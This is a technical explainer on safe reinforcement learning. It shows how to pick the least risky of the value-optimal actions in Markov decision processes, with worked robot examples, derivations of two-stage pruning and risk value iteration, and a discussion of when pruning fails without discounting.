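# Choosing the least unsafe of the value-optimal actions in reinforcement learning

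## What does it mean to choose the least unsafe of the best actions?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent receives a number as reward after each action and shifts over time toward behaviour that earns more. Several actions can earn equally high reward but differ in danger. Suppose a warehouse robot loses one point for every step it takes to reach a loading dock. It can get there in three steps either along a ledge beside a drop or through a forklift bay. At the third step, it falls off the ledge in 5 runs out of 100, while a forklift hits it in the bay in 1 run out of 100. The robot loses three points on either route, so reward alone gives it no reason to prefer one. A natural rule is to choose, among the actions with the highest expected reward, the one least likely to lead to an unsafe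 state, which here means going through the bay.

There is also a corridor that takes five steps and has no hazards. The rule does not send the robot there, because entering the corridor is not one of the best actions. Somebody might reasonably accept two extra steps to avoid a one-in-a-hundred chance of collision. Anyone who adopts the rule has ruled out that trade in advance, because the rule considers safety only when choosing among actions that tie for the most reward.

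Rules of this kind belong to safe reinforcement learning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) defines the field as learning policies that maximise expected return in problems where it is important to keep performance reasonable, respect safety constraints, or both, during or after learning.

### States, values and risks

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set $S$ of states, a set $A(s)$ of actions available in each state $s$, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ specifies which action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action.

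A state description that is enough to predict reward may not be enough to predict risk. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011) gives an example with a feed tank upstream of a distillation column. The reward depended only on how close the chosen outflow was to a target, so the time step would have been enough as the state. Failure meant that the tank level or a concentration left its permitted range, which depends on how much has already flowed out. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore had to add the past actions to the state so that the Markov condition held for risk as well.

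Rewards arrive over time, and the worth of a policy is their expected sum, with each later reward counting for less:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \;\Big|\; s_0=s\Big].$$

This is the value of $s$ under $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent takes $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ are the highest such values any policy can achieve. An action is value-optimal in $s$ when $Q^*(s,a)=V^*(s)$. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates the standard theorem that, in a finite MDP with $\gamma$ below 1, a policy is optimal from every state (uniformly optimal) exactly when it takes only value-optimal actions. So when several actions are value-optimal, the agent can take any of them without losing value, and a second criterion can choose among them.

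For danger, let $U$ be the set of unsafe states. The failure probability, or risk, of a policy is the chance of ever entering one:

$$\rho^\pi(s)=\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big(s_t\in U \text{ for some } t \;\big|\; s_0=s\big),$$

and $\rho^\pi(s,a)$ is the same probability when the first action is $a$. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes*, treat failure states as sinks: the agent never leaves them and earns nothing more, for instance because it no longer exists. Then each run contains at most one failure. If the agent can wander in and out of $U$, the number of visits and the probability of a visit come apart. A robot that strays into a forbidden zone in one run out of ten, and then stays for twenty steps, makes two visits per run on average and has a failure probability of 0.1. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024),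 in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list limits on the two quantities as separate kinds of safety constraint. The expected number of visits is never smaller than the probability, they note, so a limit on visits can serve as a cautious stand-in for a limit on the probability, which is much harder to handle directly.

With $\gamma=0.9$, the two fast routes are worth $-(1+0.9+0.81)=-2.71$ each, and the robot's choice looks like this:

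| Route | Steps | Value | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 3 | −2.71 | 0.05 |
| Forklift bay | 3 | −2.71 | 0.01 |
| Corridor | 5 | −4.10 | 0 |

The ledge and the bay tie exactly in value because reward here measures only time, and a fall takes just as long as an arrival. If reaching the dock gave a bonus, a robot that fell would miss it, and the ledge would have a lower value than the bay even without a safety rule. Geibel and Wysotzki's small grid world works like that. The agent receives no penalty for entering an error state (their name for an unsafe state), but the episode ends there, so the agent loses any reward it might have collected later.

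The example also shows why risk should be measured by a separate function. Much of the literature that García and Fernández survey measures risk by the variance of the return or by its worst outcome. Every run along the ledge returns exactly −2.71, whether the robot arrives or falls, and so does every run through the bay, so both routes have zero variance and the same worst case. Geibel and Wysotzki report a similar result in the grid world, where all policies share the same worst case, and a policy that heads for the error states as fast as possible has no higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible.

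### Why rewards shrink with time and failures do not

A discount factor lets the designer control how much the future counts, and it keeps an endless sum of rewards finite. A probability is already finite because it cannot exceed 1, and discounting it changes what it measures. Geibel and Wysotzki write risk as an expected sum of costs, in which a run that hits an error state incurs a cost of 1 exactly once and every other run incurs none. This sum equals the failure probability when the discount factor is 1. A smaller factor turns it into a discounted risk, which is never larger than the true risk and gives more weight to failures in the near future.

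The gap can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose one action leads to a certain fall at step 50, and another carries a 1% chance of a crash at step 1 and no danger after that. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted risk is $0.9^{50}\approx 0.005$ for the first action and $0.9\times 0.01=0.009$ for the second, so the first counts as safer even though it always ends in a fall.

Discounting the safety probability is correct if episodes end at random. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a discounted safety value and proves that it equals the probability of staying safe in an episode that stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also interprets the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues. At $\gamma=0.9$ such an episode lasts ten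 steps on average, so the fall at step 50 looks harmless because the run has almost always stopped by then. The discounted figure is right for a robot whose missions do end at random at that rate, but it leaves out most of the danger for a robot that keeps working. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021) therefore insist that the probability must be undiscounted to ensure safety, even when the rewards are discounted. Brázdil and colleagues likewise combine a discounted payoff with an undiscounted risk in one model.

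If the risk is not discounted, the estimates are no longer guaranteed to converge. Discounting makes the usual update a contraction, meaning that each repetition brings any two sets of estimates closer together, so they settle on a single answer. Geibel and Wysotzki warn that a method which adds discounted value to undiscounted risk may oscillate. They suggest learning with the discounted risk and keeping a second, undiscounted estimate to check against the safety limit. In their grid world, both versions arrived at the same policy, so the problem did not arise there.

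### Which number comes first

Each policy now has two numbers, so we need a way to rank the pairs. A lexicographic comparison ranks them the way a dictionary orders words. The pair with the larger first entry ranks higher, and the second entries matter only if the first entries are equal. The pair (5, 1) ranks above (4, 100) because 5 is more than 4, but below (5, 3) because the first entries tie and 3 is more than 1. Shakerinava and colleagues give the general definition for longer lists, in which the first entry that differs determines the order.

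There are two such orders for value and risk. Under the value-first rule, the agent maximises expected reward and then minimises the failure probability among the policies that achieve that maximum. Under the safety-first rule, it minimises the failure probability first and then maximises expected reward among the policies that remain. The value-first robot takes the forklift bay, the safety-first robot takes the corridor, and neither takes the ledge.

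There is no mathematical reason to prefer one order over the other. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) learn policies that maximise a first reward and then, among those policies, a second, and a designer can put either concern first. Shakerinava and colleagues derive the safety-first order from the assumption that a prospect with any chance of the unsafe outcome is less preferred than every safe one. Under either order, no gain in the second concern can make up for even a small loss in the first. If the ledge had been worth a thousandth of a point more than the bay, the value-first robot would have chosen it, at five times the risk.

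How much maximizing value conflicts with minimizing risk depends on the environment. Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world has 36 cells, with error states along two edges, one goal right beside them and another in the far corner. Each move fails to go in the intended direction with probability 0.21. The minimum-risk policy has a mean value of 0.442 over the starting cells, about 4% below the maximum-value policy's 0.46. It keeps the failure probability below 0.13 in every non-error cell, whereas two of these cells exceed 0.13 under the maximum-value policy. From one cell near the middle, the minimum-risk agent walks to the more distant goal.

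Penalties, constrained MDPs and shields are common alternatives to strict orders for taking danger into account. A penalty is a negative reward that the designer attaches to unsafe states, so that a single sum includes both reward and safety. *ROSARL* (2023), for example, looks for the smallest penalty that still makes the agent minimise its failure probability. In a constrained MDP, the agent maximises reward subject to a limit on an expected cost or on risk, such as a failure probability of at most 0.02. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield as using a model of the environment to block or overrule an agent's unsafe actions before they take effect.

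A lexicographic order doesn't require anyone to choose a number, whereas a penalty needs a size and a constraint needs a limit. Skalse and colleagues count this as an advantage when nobody knows beforehand what level of safety the environment permits.

### Two senses of "least unsafe"

Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki use "least unsafe" in a second sense, with nearly the opposite priorities. They want an agent that takes the best-performing safe action in every state or, "if no safe action exists, the least unsafe action". An action is safe if its failure probability is at or below a threshold $\theta$. When no action in a state is safe, the agent takes the one with the lowest failure probability, whatever its reward. A clearer name for this is the *safest available action*. The value-first rule instead selects the *least-unsafe value-optimal action*, which has the lowest risk among the actions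 with the highest value, where risk is calculated assuming that every later action is also value-optimal.

Fallbacks like Lee and colleagues' are common. Brázdil and colleagues maximise payoff under a bound on risk. If no policy meets the bound, they switch to the safety-first order, which minimises risk and then maximises payoff among the lowest-risk policies. The controller in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (2026) discards every action whose predicted risk exceeds a limit and takes the highest-valued of the rest. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest predicted risk.

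The meaning of "safe" also varies between papers. Heck and colleagues call a policy safe when its failure probability stays within a threshold, and reserve "safety-optimal" for a policy that achieves the minimum failure probability from every state. *ROSARL* calls a policy safe only if it achieves the minimum. With a threshold of 0.02, the robot's trip through the forklift bay is safe by Heck and colleagues' definition but unsafe by *ROSARL*'s, because the corridor has zero risk.

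With the same threshold of 0.02, Lee and colleagues' agent and the value-first agent would both take the bay, because the bay and the corridor both meet the threshold and the bay is faster. Suppose an oil spill raises the corridor's failure probability to 0.007 and the designer tightens the threshold to 0.005. Now no route meets it. Lee and colleagues' agent falls back on the corridor, regardless of its five steps. The value-first agent still drives through the bay at a risk of 0.01, because the corridor was never among its options and its choice doesn't depend on the threshold.

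## How are the least-unsafe value-optimal actions defined and computed?

The warehouse robot chooses once between routes whose risks the designer already knows. An agent that makes two or more decisions in a row has a harder problem, because the danger of an action depends partly on what the agent does afterwards.

An agent starts in state $s_0$, where it has three actions. Action $a$ ends the episode immediately, with an expected return of 10 and a failure probability of 0.10. Action $c$ also ends the episode, with an expected return of 9.9 and no risk of failure. Action $b$ gives no reward and always leads to a safe state $s_1$. There the agent takes either $d$, with an expected return of 10 and a failure probability of 0.30, or $e$, with an expected return of 9.9 and no risk of failure. Every episode ends within two steps, so discounting is unnecessary. The expected returns include any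 loss from failure.

| State | Action | Highest expected return | Chance of failing on this step | Value-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | $a$ | 10 | 0.10 | yes |
| $s_0$ | $b$ | 10 (by taking $d$ next) | 0 | yes |
| $s_0$ | $c$ | 9.9 | 0 | no |
| $s_1$ | $d$ | 10 | 0.30 | yes |
| $s_1$ | $e$ | 9.9 | 0 | no |

Actions $a$ and $b$ both have value 10 in $s_0$, because an agent that takes $b$ can then take $d$ and collect 10. The value-first rule discards $c$ and $e$, which are each 0.1 below the optimal value. The agent therefore has to take $d$ after $b$, which gives $b$ a failure probability of 0.30. The rule picks $a$, which has a failure probability of 0.10.

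### Assuming a safe continuation

An easy mistake is to break ties using the lowest failure probability that the agent could achieve from each state, counting every action available there, even those that are not value-optimal. For $s_1$ this probability is 0, because the agent could take $e$, so $b$ looks riskless and beats $a$ in the tie-break. But in $s_1$ the agent applies the value-first rule again and takes $d$, which is worth 0.1 more than $e$. As a result, it fails in 30 runs out of 100, three times as often as if it had taken $a$. The lowest achievable failure probability does have legitimate uses. Huh and Yang (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications*, learn it to find the states from which an agent can keep its risk below a chosen tolerance.

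The tie-break relied on action $e$, which the rule forbids. Allowing $e$ would not fix the calculation, because $b$ followed by $e$ gives a return of 9.9 with no risk, the same as choosing $c$ at the start. A designer who accepts $e$ should therefore have accepted $c$, and so wants a rule other than value-first.

Looking only one step ahead leads to the same bad choice. The chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step is 0.10 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, so an agent that compares these numbers takes $b$ and then faces the later risk of 0.30. One-step risk agrees with the eventual risk only if the later risks are the same whichever action the agent takes now. It is appealing because a designer can often read it directly from a model or a sensor, such as one that detects a forklift in the next cell.

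A designer can also overestimate the risk of $b$. Suppose $s_1$ has a third action $f$, with a return of 10 and a failure probability of 0.05. Now $d$ and $f$ tie for value in $s_1$, the rule selects $f$, and the risk of $b$ drops to 0.05, which makes $b$ the right choice in $s_0$. But if the designer first runs an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm and then measures the risk of the policy it returns, that policy may well contain $d$, since $d$ and $f$ have the same value. The designer would then estimate the risk of $b$ at 0.30 and choose $a$, which is twice as risky as taking $b$ and then $f$.

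An action's risk has to be calculated using the safest value-optimal continuation. Using the safest of all continuations underestimates the risk, and using an arbitrary value-optimal one can overestimate it.

### The two stages

Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives*, study how to optimise one objective and then optimise a second among the strategies that are optimal for the first. In one of their two cases, the first objective is the probability of staying safe and the second is the long-run average reward. They remove every action that is not optimal for safety, then maximise reward in the remaining MDP. The value-first rule requires the same procedure with the objectives swapped.

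The first stage handles value. The optimal values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation

$$V^*(s)=\max_{a\in A(s)}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big],$$

and the expression in brackets is $Q^*(s,a)$. Szepesvári (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes*, proves that this equation has exactly one solution when $\gamma$ is below 1. The computation, called value iteration, starts from any guess, puts it into the right-hand side, and repeats with the result. Each sweep shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ a hundred sweeps reduce it to less than 0.003% of its initial size. Szepesvári also gives a bound that needs no knowledge of the true answer: the remaining error is at most the largest change in the last sweep divided by $1-\gamma$.

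From $Q^*$ the designer reads off the set of value-optimal actions in each state,

$$A^*(s)=\{a\in A(s): Q^*(s,a)=V^*(s)\}.$$

This set always contains at least one action. Membership requires an exact equality, which rounding errors can break, so in practice checking it needs exact arithmetic or a tolerance. The pruned MDP keeps the original states, rewards and transition probabilities but allows only the actions in $A^*(s)$ in each state $s$.

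The second stage minimises the failure probability in the pruned MDP. The lowest achievable risk $\rho^*$ satisfies an equation of its own:

$$\rho^*(s)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } s\in U,\\[4pt] \displaystyle\min_{a\in A^*(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho^*(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In an unsafe state the agent has already failed, so the risk is 1 whatever it does next. In any other state, the risk of an action is the average risk of the states it may lead to, and the risk of the state is the smallest such average over the value-optimal actions. If the equation has several solutions, $\rho^*$ is the least of them. The least-unsafe value-optimal actions are those that attain the minimum in the equation. In the example, the equation gives $\rho^*(s_1)=0.30$ and $\rho^*(s_0)=\min(0.10,\,0.30)=0.10$. Mistakenly assuming a safe continuation amounts to replacing $A^*(s)$ with $A(s)$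 in the equation.

Both stages work state by state, because comparing whole policies would be infeasible. *The Fundamental Theorem*, a set of lecture notes from RL Theory, points out that the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. With 20 states and 4 actions in each, there are $4^{20}$ policies, about a trillion.

### Why pruning keeps every optimal policy

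The procedure is correct only if the policies of the pruned MDP are the same as the value-optimal policies of the original. Otherwise, the second stage might select a lower-value policy because it is safer, or miss the safest optimal policy because pruning removed it.

The theorem that Shakerinava and colleagues restate rules out both, and a short calculation proves it. Let $g(s,a)=V^*(s)-Q^*(s,a)$ be the value that the agent gives up by taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally from then on. This loss is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $a$ is value-optimal. The total loss of any policy is the discounted sum of the losses along the way:

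$$V^*(s)-V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t g(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

To see why, use the definition of $Q^*$ to write the expected loss at step $t$ as the expectation of $V^*(s_t)-r_t-\gamma V^*(s_{t+1})$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$ and add up the first $n$ steps. The $V^*$ terms cancel in pairs, apart from the one at each end, and what remains is

$$V^*(s)-\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]-\gamma^n\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^*(s_n)\big].$$

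As $n$ grows, the middle term tends to $V^\pi(s)$. The last term tends to zero, because $V^*$ can't exceed the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$ in size while $\gamma^n$ shrinks without limit. (This step can fail when rewards are undiscounted and episodes may go on forever. In the two-step example it holds because the episode is over.)

A sum of non-negative terms is zero only if every term is zero, so a policy loses no value exactly when it has zero probability of ever taking an action outside $A^*$. In the example, an agent that takes $b$ and then $e$ loses $0+0.1$, the difference between 10 and 9.9.

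The argument holds for any policy, including one that chooses actions at random or based on the full history. Szepesvári proves that a policy using only actions in $A^*$ is optimal by applying the Bellman equation repeatedly. RL Theory gives a criterion from which the converse follows in one line for policies that depend only on the current state. The sum of losses proves both directions at once and also covers the case where the designer cares about only one starting state, $s_0$. A policy that is optimal from $s_0$ may take suboptimal actions in states it never reaches from there, but those actions don't affect its risk from $s_0$.

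Every policy in the pruned MDP therefore has the same value, $V^*$, so the second stage can minimise risk without checking the reward again.

### Solving the risk equation

The risk equation has no discount factor, so it can have more than one solution, and the definition must specify the least one. Suppose the warehouse robot parks at the dock for good. The dock then leads only to itself, and its equation is $\rho(\text{dock})=\rho(\text{dock})$, which every number satisfies. If we choose 1, the ledge has a risk of $0.05\times 1+0.95\times 1=1$ and so does the forklift bay, so risk no longer distinguishes the two routes. The least solution assigns 0 to the dock, which gives the ledge a risk of 0.05 and the forklift bay a risk of 0.01.

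Value iteration finds the least solution if it starts from zero. Set $\rho_0(s)=1$ for unsafe states and $\rho_0(s)=0$ for all others, and then repeat

$$\rho_{k+1}(s)=\min_{a\in A^*(s)}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho_k(s')\qquad\text{for } s\notin U.$$

The value $\rho_k(s)$ is the lowest probability of entering an unsafe state within $k$ steps, over all policies of the pruned MDP. In the example, $\rho_1(s_0)=0$ because of $b$, which reproduces the one-step mistake, but $\rho_2(s_0)=0.10$.

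A longer horizon can only add failures, so the estimates never fall as $k$ increases. They also can't exceed 1, so they converge. Their limit satisfies the risk equation, and it is the least solution because any other solution is at or above $\rho_0$. Applying the update to both preserves this order, so the other solution is also at or above every $\rho_k$.

Convergence can be very slow, and there is no counterpart to the error bound from the first stage. For example, suppose a state's only value-optimal action keeps the agent there with probability 0.999 and moves it to an unsafe state with probability 0.001. The agent eventually reaches the unsafe state, so the true risk is 1. The first two sweeps give estimates of 0.001 and 0.001999. A program that stops once the estimate changes by less than 0.001 would stop after the second sweep and report a risk of about 0.2%. Even after a thousand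 sweeps, the estimate is only 0.63. Any error from stopping early is an underestimate of the risk.

A step in Busatto-Gaston and colleagues' proof suggests a remedy. The designer starts with the set $U$ and repeatedly adds every state in which each available action has some chance of leading into the set, until there are none left to add. Each state left outside has an action that is certain to keep the agent outside, so its risk is exactly 0. From each state inside, the agent has some chance of failing within a limited number of steps whatever it does. Once the designer fixes the risk of the outside states at 0, the risk equation has only one solution, and value iteration converges to it from any starting point. The designer can then run value iteration twice, upwards from 0 and downwards from 1, and stop when the two results are close enough. For the state with the 0.001 drop, the downward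 run stays at 1, and the wide gap between the runs shows that the 0.2% figure can't be trusted. In the warehouse, the parked robot's dock is left outside the set, so its risk is fixed at 0.

Once the zero values of $\rho$ are fixed, a linear-programming solver can also find the exact solution. It maximises the sum of all $\rho(s)$, subject to $\rho(s)\le\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s')$ for every $s$ outside $U$ and every $a$ in $A^*(s)$.

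### Why the minimising actions are enough

Solving the risk equation gives $\rho^*(s)$, but the agent also needs a policy. A natural candidate takes, in every state, an action that attains the minimum in the equation. Showing that this works requires a separate argument, because the proof of a similar theorem does not carry over. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that theorem for any number of ordered objectives by restricting the actions one objective at a time, but they assume a discount factor below 1 for every objective. Failure probability does not meet that condition, even in their own model of safety, where the multiplier on the safety coordinate is exactly 1.

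One half of the claim is that no policy of the pruned MDP has a risk below $\rho^*(s)$. This follows directly because, under any such policy, the probability of ever failing is at least the probability of failing within $k$ steps, which is at least $\rho_k(s)$ for every $k$.

For the other half, let $\mu$ be a policy that always takes a minimising action. Under $\mu$ the risk equation holds without the minimum, as an ordinary average, and we can apply it $k$ times in a row:

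$$\rho^*(s)=\Pr\nolimits_\mu(\text{failure within } k \text{ steps})+\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\rho^*(s_k)\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{no failure within } k \text{ steps}\}\big].$$

The last term is the risk still ahead of the agent in the runs where it has survived so far. It can't be negative, so the probability that $\mu$ fails within $k$ steps is at most $\rho^*(s)$. This holds for every $k$, so the probability that $\mu$ ever fails is also at most $\rho^*(s)$. No policy can have a lower failure probability than $\rho^*(s)$, so $\mu$ achieves the minimum.

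This argument works because the agent is trying to avoid something. If it were trying to reach a state instead, the argument could fail at the last term, because the agent might be able to reach its target at any time but keep putting it off. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues show that in that case a strategy can use only optimal-looking actions and still not be optimal. For avoidance, they prove that a strategy has the lowest risk exactly when it uses only minimising actions, which is slightly stronger than the result above. Their theorem applies to any finite MDP with absorbing unsafe states, so it applies to the pruned one once the designer makes the unsafe states absorbing. Doing this after the first stage is harmless, because nothing that follows a failure changes whether the agent has failed. Doing it before the first stage would change the rewards that the agent can earn after a failure,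 and possibly the set $A^*$, unless the unsafe states are already dead ends.

The policy $\mu$ is deterministic and chooses each action using only the current state, regardless of where the agent started. So every finite MDP with discounted rewards has at least one deterministic policy with the highest value from every state and, among all policies with that value, the lowest failure probability from every state.

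Other ways of combining value and risk don't guarantee this much. Lee and colleagues construct a small example in which their own threshold rule never converges. The agent is in a state next to a failure state, with one intermediate state between it and the goal. It chooses left (towards failure) or right (towards the goal), and moves in that direction with probability $p$ and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the intermediate state, where it has no choice, it reaches the goal with probability $1-p$ and otherwise goes back. The agent loses one point per step, so it benefits from ending the episode quickly, even by failing.

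With $p=0.6$ and a risk threshold of 0.77, going left now has a failure probability of 0.75 if the agent plans to go right on all later visits. That is within the threshold, and left ends the episode sooner, so the agent switches its plan to left. But if it plans to go left on later visits too, the failure probability of left rises to 0.79, which is over the threshold. Right is still within the threshold, at 0.68, so the agent switches back and the cycle starts again. This happens because the set of permitted actions depends on the risks, which depend on the policy, which in turn depends on the set of permitted actions.

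The value-first rule has no such loop, because the set $A^*$ depends only on rewards and transitions and is fixed before any risks are computed.

### Failure as a cost

Planning software usually minimises expected costs and has no special routine for the probability of an event. In Geibel and Wysotzki's definition, failure probability is already an expected undiscounted cost of 1, charged once in each run that fails. When the agent can fail and carry on, the designer has to stop the software from charging a run twice. Huh and Yang do this by adding a flag $x_t$ to the state. It starts at 1 and drops to 0 for good after the first visit to an unsafe state:

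$$x_0=1,\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t\notin U\}.$$

The cost at time $t$ is $x_t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t\in U\}$. If a run goes safe, safe, unsafe, unsafe, safe, unsafe, the flag $x_t$ is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 and the costs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0. The total cost is 1, although the agent spent three steps in unsafe states.

The next value of the flag depends only on the current state and the current flag, so the pair $(s_t,x_t)$ still has the Markov property. Adding the flag at most doubles the number of states. It doesn't affect the first stage, because rewards and transitions don't depend on it, so each state has the same set $A^*(s)$ whether the flag is up or down. Huh and Yang minimise this cost over all actions. For the value-first rule, the designer restricts the software's choice to the actions in $A^*(s)$.

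When unsafe states are absorbing, the flag is unnecessary. It is enough to charge each action its one-step risk,

$$c(s,a)=\sum_{s'\in U}P(s'\mid s,a)\qquad\text{for } s\notin U,$$

and to charge nothing after a failure. The eventual risk of a policy is then the expected sum of its one-step risks up to the first failure. For $a$ the sum is 0.10, and for $b$ followed by $d$ it is $0+0.30$. An agent that looks only one step ahead sees the first term of this sum and ignores the rest.

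Huh and Yang assume that every episode ends after finitely many steps, whatever the agent does. Then several sweeps of value iteration, taken together, shrink the error by a fixed factor, so the starting point doesn't matter. A robot that can park or circle forever violates this assumption, so the designer needs to start from zero or use the fixed zeros.

The rule penalises only the first entry into a forbidden zone, which matters in environments where the agent can recover from a failure. After the flag drops, no action is penalised, and the agent continues to maximise reward. If staying in the zone and leaving it are equally good for reward, the rule doesn't make the agent leave. A designer who cares how long the agent stays can remove the flag, so that the second stage minimises the expected number of unsafe steps instead. That number may be infinite if the agent can't avoid returning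 to the zone.

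## When does keeping only the optimal actions lose the optimum?

Pruning is safe with discounted rewards because a reward's value shrinks toward zero if the agent keeps putting it off. Many tasks have no discount. For example, a designer who wants a robot to deliver a parcel, and doesn't mind when, might give it a reward of 1 for the delivery and add up the rewards without discounting them.

Suppose the robot is holding the parcel and has two actions. "Go" delivers the parcel and ends the task for a reward of 1, but damages the robot in 10 runs out of 100. "Stay" earns nothing and leaves the robot where it is. Both actions have a value of 1, because a robot that stays now can still go on the next step, so pruning keeps both. The second stage then selects "stay", which has the lower failure probability because it carries no risk. The robot faces the same choice on every later step and stays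 each time, so it never fails but never delivers the parcel, and earns 0 instead of 1.

The pruned MDP still contains the policy of staying forever, which isn't value-optimal. The risk equation for this state is $\rho=\min(0.10,\,\rho)$, and its least solution, 0, is correctly the risk of that policy. The robot can stay any number of times without losing value, as long as it eventually goes. Every policy that is certain to go at some point has a value of 1 and a risk of 0.10, and the value-first rule should select one of these.

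### Discounts and deadlines

With a discount factor of 0.9, "stay" is worth 0.9 and the designer removes it. But the discount penalises every delay, including useful ones. Suppose the robot can also take a detour that delivers the parcel two steps later with no risk of damage. Without a discount, the detour ties with "go", and the value-first rule should choose the detour. With the discount, the detour is worth only 0.81, so pruning removes it and the robot chooses "go", which has a 0.10 risk of damage. A small penalty for every step has the same drawback.

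A discount factor very close to 1 doesn't help much. At 0.9999, "stay" is worth 0.9999 and the detour about 0.9998. An exact comparison still removes both, but a program that allows for rounding errors of 0.001 keeps them, and the robot may again stay forever.

A deadline works better. With one step left, going earns 1 and staying earns 0, so "stay" is removed. With more steps left, "stay" is kept, but the robot can't put off the delivery past the last step. The detour still ties with "go" whenever there is time for it. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025) describes an algorithm of this form. It computes a separate value for each number of remaining steps and prunes actions one objective at a time. This takes more computation, and the designer has to choose a deadline.

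### Why reaching a goal differs from staying safe

A policy is locally optimal if it takes only optimal actions, and globally optimal if it achieves the optimal value. "Stay forever" is locally but not globally optimal. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) point out the same gap in *dtControl 2+ε*, a paper on a tool that turns policies into small decision trees. They note that taking an action once and then playing optimally can be worth more than always taking that action, for example if the action loops back to the same state.

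In the proof for discounted rewards, the value that the agent could still collect after $n$ steps drops out as $n$ grows. Without a discount it may remain, so a policy $\pi$ that uses only value-optimal actions has the value

$$V^\pi(s)=V^*(s)-\lim_{n\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[V^*(s_n)\big].$$

If the optimal values are finite, the sign of the rewards decides what happens next:

- When rewards are never negative, the limit can be positive, and the policy then falls short by that amount. For the robot that stays forever, $V^*(s_n)$ is 1 at every step, so it loses everything.
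- When rewards are never positive, $V^*$ can't be positive either, so subtracting the limit can't reduce the policy's value. Every locally optimal policy is then globally optimal.

Reaching a goal belongs to the first kind, because it amounts to earning 1 on arrival. Staying safe belongs to the second, because it amounts to losing 1 on failure. An agent can put off a gain forever and so never get it, but putting off a loss forever does no harm. (The warehouse robot, which loses a point per step, also belongs to the second kind, so pruning works for it without a discount.)

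The order of the objectives therefore matters for the computation. Pruning actions by failure probability, as in the safety-first order, is always exact. The value-first order prunes them by reward, which may leave policies that never collect the reward if there is no discount.

### Making the second objective punish delay

Besides the safety-first order, Busatto-Gaston and colleagues consider an agent that first maximises the probability of reaching a target, then minimises the expected number of steps among the runs that reach it. The average excludes runs that never reach the target because their number of steps is not finite. The method for this case has three stages.

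1. Compute $\mathrm{Val}(s)$, the highest probability of reaching the target from each state $s$.
2. Remove every action that doesn't preserve this probability on average, and every state where it is zero. The remaining policies include all the optimal ones, but also some that stall.
3. Change the transition probabilities to
$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=P(s'\mid s,a)\,\frac{\mathrm{Val}(s')}{\mathrm{Val}(s)},$$
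and find the policy with the lowest expected number of steps in the new model.

The new probabilities describe how the agent moves in the runs that succeed. Suppose an optimal action leads with equal probability to two cells, one with a success probability of 0.9 and the other with 0.3, so the success probability before the action is 0.6. The new probabilities are $0.5\times 0.9/0.6=0.75$ and $0.5\times 0.3/0.6=0.25$, so successful runs pass through the better cell three times as often as the other.

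Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that a policy is optimal for reaching the target in the original model exactly when it reaches the target with probability 1 in the new one. A policy that might stall forever takes an infinite expected number of steps in the new model, so minimising the expected number of steps rules it out. The method runs in polynomial time and needs only two calls to a standard model checker, a program that computes such probabilities and policies from a description of the model.

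They tested it on Frozen Lake, a grid world in which a robot must cross slippery ice to reach a target without falling into a hole. They generated 100 random layouts of 10 by 10 cells and compared their policy with one from the model checker Storm that only maximises the probability of reaching the target. The two policies reach the target equally often. In one layout, their policy took 33.85 steps on average in successful runs, and Storm's took 345.34. Storm's policy had the robot loop around one area until it happened to slip out. Storm's policy took at least twice as many steps in about nine out of ten layouts, and at least a thousand times as many in 23 of the 100. In another layout, the averages were about 13 steps for their policy and 149,000 for Storm's.

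These results show that a pure reachability objective does little to discourage delay, even in small grids. They do not show pruning failing, because Storm's policies were globally optimal for the objective it was given.

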